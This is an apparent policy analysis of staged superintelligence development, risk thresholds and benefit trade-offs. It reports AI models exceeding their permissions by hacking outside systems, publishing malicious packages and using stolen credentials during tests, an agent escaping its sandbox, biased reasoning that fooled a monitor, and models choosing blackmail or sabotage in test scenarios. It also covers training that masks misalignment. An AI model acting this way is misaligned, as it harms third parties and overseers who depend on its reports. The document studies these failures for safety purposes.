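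Even investigators with good access can remain unsure what the evidence shows. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic, but could not publish, had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A staged plan therefore needs a rule for unclear results. Developers benefit from poor tests if they may proceed unless a test reveals danger. Requiring tests to show that the system is safe gives developers a reason to improve the tests, because poor ones would hold them back.

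Repairs can fail too. Developers who retrain a model until it passes a test may remove only the behaviour that the test measured, leaving a fault that would show up in a new test.

The last step is the decision to proceed or stop, and the people who make it will usually have spent a great deal on the system and want to use it. Limits that move whenever a model gets close to them would be a warning sign. Companies have shown some willingness to pause. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about self-improvement. Both companies chose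 to pause, so we still don't know whether developers would accept a stop that someone else ordered. The timing of a pause matters as well as its length, and Bostrom advises pausing just before deployment.

### Trusting AI to make AI safe

Human researchers could not keep up with fast recursive self-improvement, so the plan needs AI to speed up safety research as well. This looks circular, because we need the research before we can trust the AI, and relying on the AI's research already requires trusting it.

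People can escape the circle when a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, they can run a machine-checkable proof through a checker or test a new training method on existing models. They can't check this way a claim that a safeguard will hold for a system nobody has built, and the later stages depend on such claims.

Another approach is to use AI that is good enough to help but too weak to deceive its overseers. This works only if such a level of ability exists and AI stays at it long enough to finish the job. Developers might also build a chain of trust, in which people check one generation thoroughly, that generation helps them check a slightly more capable one, and so on. This avoids circular reasoning because the chain starts with human checks. But each link can pass on errors from the one before, and by the tenth link the people in charge may be relying on arguments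 that none of them can follow.

AI probably helps most with work that a computer can score automatically, such as making a training program run faster. Nobody can automatically score whether an AI's good behaviour will last as its abilities grow. If this is right, automation will speed up capability research more than safety research, and the gap between them will widen at every stage unless developers hold capability back. Faisal describes one way to do this, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training an internal model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would give overseers time to study the model before it worked on its successor, but if the ban also covered safety research, it would delay the model's help with that work.

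### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a version of the staged plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had stressed that stopping anyone from building superintelligence would be risky and difficult, since that might take something like global surveillance.

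The proposal limits capability itself rather than relying on alignment alone. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. This is a sensible precaution, because people who can't follow what a system is doing can't tell whether it is still aligned, and so wouldn't know when to correct it.

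To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives the word that actually comes next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its loss is L = −(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

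Pachocki (2026) argues for this yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on the grounds that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Understanding what came before helps a model predict the last line of a proof or the end of a detective story. Perplexity also has a practical advantage over a limit on computing power, because it reflects improvements in training methods that get more out of the same chips.

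In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) welcomes the measure but finds two obvious problems with it. It covers only pretraining, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into fragments differently and learn from different data. OpenAI also admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its published curve may be an artefact of measurement. Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is the most damaging point for a safety limit, because developers need to know what a system just below the limit could do, and they can't work that out from a perplexity score. They also can't use the score to work out how far the system exceeds people, which is the quantity that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

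The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin notes that it does not set a first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or give a penalty for those that don't. It does offer a basis for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. The writer Stephen Downes (2026) is harsher. His comment *People must remain in control of the future*, which shares the post's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair as long as the first threshold has no number, but it is too dismissive of the principle, since a company that had to demonstrate its safeguards before each threshold would face a real constraint.

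### Kaplan's reply

Four days later Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan also argued against basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, a model tries tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal gives their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

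| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most, which is what a safety limit needs to be based on.

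The argument works against a limit based on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki's common limits would be based on loss "and other measurements". The worry about incentives is harder to answer. As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies under a pretraining limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. The second concern applies to almost any limit on capability, because if research continues during a pause, the next system may be a much larger step than regulators planned for.

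Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability score taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can get past safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors placed inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information, including how well people oversee its AI agents' actions. These measures are closer to what a developer needs to know before starting another stage, but a company learns the final capability score only once the model exists, whereas loss helps forecast a model's strength earlier in training. It would make sense to use loss as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether to proceed. None of them is a probability of catastrophe, so a company could meet every threshold without knowing whether the risk was three in a million or three in a hundred.

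### The arithmetic of steps and layers

The Compton threshold allows each of 20 generations a risk of only about 1.5 in ten million. Suppose instead that each generation has a 99.9% chance of leaving people in control, and that people never regain control once they lose it. The chance that they keep control through all 20 generations is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so the total risk is about 2%, roughly 6,600 times the threshold.

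Splitting the transition into smaller steps lowers the total risk only if the risk of each step shrinks faster than the number of steps grows. If 20 steps carry a total risk of about 2%, then 40 steps with half the risk each still carry about 2%. Suppose instead that halving the size of a step cuts its risk to a quarter, because overseers understand a system better when it closely resembles the last one. Doubling the number of steps then halves the total risk. Even on that generous assumption, cutting the total from 2% to three in a million would take about 130,000 steps, so the safeguards must also become far more reliable.

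The usual way to get high reliability from unreliable parts is to use several layers. Developers can train a model to behave well, isolate it from the outside world and have a monitor watch it. If each layer fails to stop 1% of dangerous acts, and the failures are independent, all three will fail on one dangerous act in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

If the layers do not fail independently, the chance that A, B and C all fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has) × P(C fails, given that both have), and the last two factors may be close to 1. If one dangerous act in 1,000 defeats all three layers for the same reason, each layer can still have an overall failure rate of 1%, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as if they were independent. Yet all three would fail together at least once in 1,000 dangerous acts, a thousand times more often than multiplying the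 three failure rates suggests. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

### Training that works on the test and elsewhere

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most encouraging evidence about present methods. The study used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

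A less direct method worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The model reached about the same 1% with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in those conversations never faced temptation. It also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

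Training on scenarios similar to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from the training scenarios. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have approved it too easily.

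The study is also an early example of AI doing safety work. Claude wrote the dilemmas, drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%. They used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. They also tried selecting training examples with a model that scores answers, but got worse results, probably because that model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these scenarios. An AI assistant can pass its faults on to the work without any intention to deceive. The researchers discovered the problem here by measuring the outcome, which they could do because the system they were training was safe to test.

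These experiments used older models, but they show that some alignment training carries over well to new situations and some hardly at all. A staged plan requires developers to know in advance whether their training will carry over to situations that no earlier model has faced.

### Four intrusions during tests

Current safeguards have already failed in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test setup had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of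 about 481 million found no other case as severe.

Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. It published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, researchers restarted the model partway through the run with clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged more often that harm was possible but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and treated this as part of the exercise.

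In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because it accepted what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and none of them tried to hide what they had done. Biased reasoning would be a serious fault in an AI that does safety research, even one with no secret goal. Such an AI could persuade itself that a safeguard works because that would complete the assignment, and then give its overseers a confident but mistaken report.

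The incidents also show how one cause can remove several layers at once. Because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and the testers relied on isolation. When isolation failed, only the models' own training was left. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but another monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's view that nothing was real, so the model's training and that monitor would have failed together.

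Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This large improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause for the original fault. The faulty internet connection can't explain everything either, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

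### What present results say about later systems

A recursion would involve millions of runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour matters. An agent that cheated in 1% of its runs would cheat about 10,000 times in every million. This would not mean a 1% risk of catastrophe, because most cheating does little harm and people can correct it. A perfect score would not show that the risk was zero either, and it would take an enormous number of trials to support a claim that the risk was as low as three in a million.

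Tests and incidents involving current models can give stronger evidence that methods are not ready than that they are ready. If safeguards fail with models that people can still switch off, examine and retrain, we have good reason to doubt that the same safeguards would hold for superintelligence. A clean record would be much weaker evidence that they would hold, since current models are too weak to gain a lasting advantage by misbehaving. We also can't infer the likelihood of catastrophe from today's failures, because better training may stop a model from ignoring signs of harm, and a more capable model might understand its instructions better.

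The trend across model generations is more informative than any single rate. If the staged plan were working, results on held-out audits would improve and incidents would become less serious as capability rose, and developers would understand why. At the end of 2026, some of this is happening. Anthropic's newer models are less reckless in reconstructions of its worst incident, and the company has found less biased reasoning in its released models over time. But oversight is getting harder, and Anthropic can't fully explain either the fault in Mythos 5 or the improvement since, so a developer following the plan strictly would not yet raise the limit.

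## Setting the limit: three in a million and its precedents

Anyone who pauses between generations of AI to check the safeguards needs to know how low the risk must be before work can resume. The most commonly proposed limit comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists had to consider whether their weapon might end all life on Earth, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said how high a chance of this he would accept.

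### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work, and Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough to continue it, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled from Berkeley that summer to consult Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and that the two concluded that only further experiments could confirm that a bomb would not ignite the air.

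Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, soon calculated that ignition was very unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy fusion would produce in hot air with the energy the air would lose, mainly as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces more energy than the air loses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose pessimistic values. Even with those values, the air lost more energy than fusion produced at every temperature they considered.

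The margin narrowed at high temperatures, however, and the report could not exclude a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Physicists at Oak Ridge did not measure the fusion rate until the 1950s. It was lower than the report had assumed, so the real margin was wider.

### A figure with no calculation behind it

The limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved higher than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton also told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

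Buck's account therefore contains both a limit and an estimate just below it, and the estimate is almost certainly wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) looked for its source and found nothing resembling a probability in the 1946 report, and no result from which anyone could derive one. When another scientist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

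Bethe's explanation of the figure changed over time. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, quotes Bethe's published view that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations and had gone on worrying. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Teller's memories support the idea that Compton was worried. He recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the problem as one of the main reasons to give the bomb physicists a separate site.

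Bethe also became more certain over time. Soon after the war, Time magazine reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". He had dropped such qualifications by the 1970s.

Later accounts disagree about when Compton set the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues place his exchange with Oppenheimer after the defeat of Germany, but Wiescher and Langanke date their talk to the summer of 1942, when German scientists might have been ahead. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that fear of a German bomb persuaded the two men to continue while they tried to quantify the risk. If Compton chose his limit then, he was under far more pressure than he would have been in 1945. But the only evidence for the number is a journalist's paraphrase of what Compton remembered many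 years later, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. We therefore have to judge the Compton threshold on its merits rather than on Compton's authority.

### From burning air to loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues use the story to show how far standards might slip. During the Cold War, some people thought it better to risk nuclear war than to lose to the Soviet Union. Officials in an AI race might similarly accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk to stay near Compton's figure of three in a million. They don't derive that figure from anything about AI, and "near" allows for a somewhat higher risk.

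They also apply the number to a different event, loss of control, which people might survive. Compton's limit concerned the destruction of the Earth. If one loss of control in ten led to an existential catastrophe, a limit of three in a million on loss of control would hold the existential risk from that source to three in ten million. It would not prevent a permanent tyranny under rulers who kept control of their AI. A limit on existential risk would cover both dangers, but loss of control is easier to define and to watch for.

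Hendrycks and colleagues call three in a million a "6σ" threshold, which could mislead a reader who knows some statistics. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, the chance of a result more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion, roughly 3,000 times smaller than Compton's figure.

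The label makes sense only as a convention from manufacturing. In the Six Sigma method, which Motorola developed in the 1980s, engineers aim to keep the average of a process six standard deviations from the point where a part becomes defective. They assume the average will drift by 1.5 standard deviations over time, which leaves 4.5. The chance of a result beyond that distance is about 3.4 in a million. A factory can check this rate by counting faulty parts, but the transition to superintelligence would happen only once, and nobody knows the probability distribution of its outcomes.

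### Zero, a number or a consensus

The strictest version of the near-zero standard allows no risk at all. Yampolskiy comes close to it when he denies that partial safety exists where existential harm is possible. Nobody could meet this standard literally, even by doing nothing, because the world already faces some background risk. For example, Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. A more workable version would require well-tested theory to show that a catastrophe is impossible, as Bethe claimed it did for the bomb. This version would rule out superintelligence until someone had such a theory.

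Commenting on a safety index of AI companies in December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of loss of control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Because this is a yearly rate and the Compton threshold is a total, the comparison depends on how long the danger lasts. At Russell's rate, the risk would take about 300 years to add up to three in a million. If all the danger fell within a single year, his limit would be 300 times stricter than Compton's.

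The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of very powerful AI. Despite its name, the constant estimates the risk but doesn't set a limit on it, so someone would still have to decide what probability is too high. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated it and got similar answers, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

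The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, sets no numerical limit on risk. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

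Leaving out a number helped such different people agree, and it spares scientists from estimating a probability when they may have no sound way to do so. But it leaves "safely" undefined. One scientist might call a 1% risk safe while another would reject a risk of one in a million, and both could join the same consensus without noticing that they disagreed. "Controllably" is a separate requirement. A superintelligence that treated people well but that nobody could correct might satisfy a limit on existential risk, but it would not be controllable. The condition of public support is more about who may accept the risk than about how large it may be.

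### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals limit the risk of sudden death that a reactor poses to its neighbours to 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or about one in two million a year. The commission also uses a figure for how often a reactor core may suffer serious damage. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sets an upper limit above which a risk is normally intolerable and a much lower level at which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

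| Setting | Limit or target | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Compton's reported limit | 3 in 1 million, once | Destruction of the Earth |
| Advanced AI, Russell's figure | 1 in 100 million per year | Loss of control |
| US nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Serious damage to the core |
| US nuclear plants | About 1 in 2 million per year | Sudden death of an average person living nearby |
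| Airliners | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each kind of system failure that could destroy the aircraft |
| Britain, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of one worker |
| Britain, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of one exposed person |
| Britain, broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million per year | Death of one exposed person |
| Britain, large industrial accidents | 1 in 5,000 per year | One accident that kills 50 or more people |
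| British radioactive waste sites | 1 in 100,000 per year, with efforts to reach 1 in 1 million | Serious harm to people in the most exposed group |
| Particle colliders, Kent's argument | Far below 1 in 10^15 per year | Death of everyone |

The aircraft limit is numerically 3,000 times smaller than Compton's, but it covers only one kind of failure for one hour of flight. Its designers started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting allowance of one in ten million per flight hour among about 100 possible failures. An airliner that used up the whole allowance would have a 0.6% chance of a catastrophic failure over a lifetime of 60,000 flight hours. A limit on the whole transition would be divided among generations of AI in the same way.

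Russell's comparison with reactors also depends on which figure one chooses. One in a hundred million a year is 10,000 times stricter than the American figure for core damage, and closer to what engineers calculate for the safest recent reactor designs than to what regulators require of existing plants.

Compton's three in a million does not look especially cautious beside these limits, but they were set for smaller accidents. Britain treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual, and Compton's figure is only three times that. None of these industries could kill the whole population in one accident, so their regulators never had to decide what limit would be right for that.

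### The collider debate

Physicists did have to consider that case when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open a new particle collider in 1999. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also tried to put an upper bound on the risk without relying on theory alone, using the fact that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

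One group, Dar and colleagues, used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run below one in 50 million. They concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and a one-in-50-million risk in each would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other group, Busza and colleagues, at first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

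These bounds are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. He multiplied the bound of one in 50 million by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He said that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is a standard method of risk analysis, although the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd".

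Kent then worked out a limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which require efforts to reduce the risk until it is below one in a million a year. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people. To keep expected deaths the same, an accident that killed six billion would have to be about a billion times less likely, which gives a limit of roughly one in 10^15 a year. Kent also calculated a limit that counts future people. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives 100 years, there will be 10^17 lives. That is about ten million times as many people as were alive when he wrote, so the limit falls to one in 10^22 a year.

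The result depends heavily on which existing rule one extends. Britain's limit for large industrial accidents is a one in 5,000 chance per year of 50 deaths, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by today's 8.2 billion people gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, more than a thousand times looser than Kent's. The waste rule is a target that a site can often meet at modest cost, while the limit for large accidents is the level above which a risk is intolerable, so neither is obviously the right model. Both are far stricter than the Compton threshold.

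Some people at the laboratories preferred the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent thinks an unavoidable danger can't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He admits that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable. Even this more lenient test would be 3,000 times stricter than Compton's limit if all the danger from AI fell within a single year.

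Kent also concedes that his approach largely leaves out benefits, and that weighing them might justify a looser limit. Whatever the exact figure, he wants people to agree on a limit well before an experiment, and to have experts with no stake in the experiment judge whether it meets the limit. The collider case supports this advice, because capable physicists misread their own figures when they were defending a project in their field. It also suggests that the scientific consensus the Statement on Superintelligence calls for would be worth much less if most of the scientists worked for AI companies.

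### Twenty-five thousand expected deaths

For one person, a three-in-a-million chance of dying is small, about the average American's risk of dying in a road accident over nine days. Across 8.2 billion people, it amounts to about 25,000 expected deaths. That number is an average over two possible outcomes, a three-in-a-million chance that everyone dies and a 999,997-in-a-million chance that no one does.

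Kent's test is to ask whether we would allow a project certain to kill 25,000 people. Most of us would refuse if its purpose were to satisfy curiosity about particles, and many would refuse even for a large benefit. Someone who accepts the Compton threshold but would reject those certain deaths has to explain why the gamble is better. But risk analysts usually assume that people are averse to risk, and that a disaster that kills N people is at least N times as bad as one death. Together these assumptions make the gamble at least as bad as the certain loss.

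Some regulators have gone further and required large accidents to be disproportionately rare. The Netherlands adopted a guideline for dangerous industrial sites under which the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. The limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and one in 10 million for one that kills 100. Expected deaths are therefore capped at 0.0001 a year for the smaller accident and 0.00001 for the larger. Extending the rule to the deaths of all 8.2 billion people, which it was not designed for, would give a limit of about one in 10^23 a year.

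Extinction also differs in kind from other disasters because nobody would be left to compensate victims or change the rules, as survivors can after an industrial accident. It would also end human culture and prevent all future generations. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths would be nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must care about something besides those deaths, and has a reason to set a stricter limit than the calculation gives.

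If only people alive today matter, each death counts equally, and we are neutral about risk, then the whole harm of a three-in-a-million extinction risk is 25,000 expected deaths. A large enough benefit to people alive today could outweigh that harm. The case for a stricter limit therefore depends partly on moral questions that industrial standards can't settle.

### Why AI is harder to judge than the bomb

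Even if three in a million is the right limit, the bomb may be a poor precedent for applying it. The bomb's designers could calculate how much energy the air would gain and lose. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear weapons rested on rigorous physics, while AI research often advances by trial and error with little theory. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do. They have no equation showing that whatever keeps an AI under control outweighs whatever might make it escape at every level of ability.

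The contrast is real, but the physicists' knowledge was limited. They went ahead with the first test before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they were wrong about related questions. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but this proved very difficult. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about six megatons and got fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. The argument about the atmosphere held despite such uncertainty because it rested on pessimistic assumptions and still left a margin of safety.

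A lack of theory also doesn't justify accepting a higher risk. Without theory, it is harder to tell whether an intelligence explosion meets the limit, which gives a cautious decision-maker a reason to wait. Critics can fairly reply that a limit nobody knows how to check may amount to a ban. The precedent of the bomb doesn't resolve this objection, because its physicists never calculated a probability to compare with three in a million. They were satisfied by an argument that the reaction could not sustain itself, and AI developers don't yet have an argument of that kind.

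## Weighing the limit against the benefits to people alive today

Kent conceded that his limit on collider risks largely left out the benefits. This omission matters little for a particle collider, which offers the public little besides knowledge. Superintelligence, however, might cure most diseases and halt ageing. If it did, some people would die because a limit had delayed it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues from this possibility that people alive today should often accept far more than a near-zero risk.

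### Surgery or Russian roulette

About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will die even if nobody builds it, most within a few decades. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the small daily risk of death adds up until the patient dies. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but success would bring many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die before the operation.

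The argument assumes a person-affecting view, although Bostrom's earlier work treated future generations as a central reason to avoid extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he would not defend this view as correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

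If only existing people count, the Compton threshold looks very strict. The risk it allows amounts to 25,000 expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die every three and a half hours. If superintelligence would prevent most ordinary deaths, delaying it by even one day to remove that risk entirely would lead to several times more deaths than it prevented.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (one divided by the death rate).

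If the chance of failure is x, launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for better lives. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

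x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Assuming life gets no better than it is now, the formula gives a limit as low as three in a million only if a successful launch adds no more than about an hour to the average person's life.

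### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage g each year. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The expected number of years of life for someone alive today is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts years lived before the launch. The second counts years lived after it, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

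p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower.

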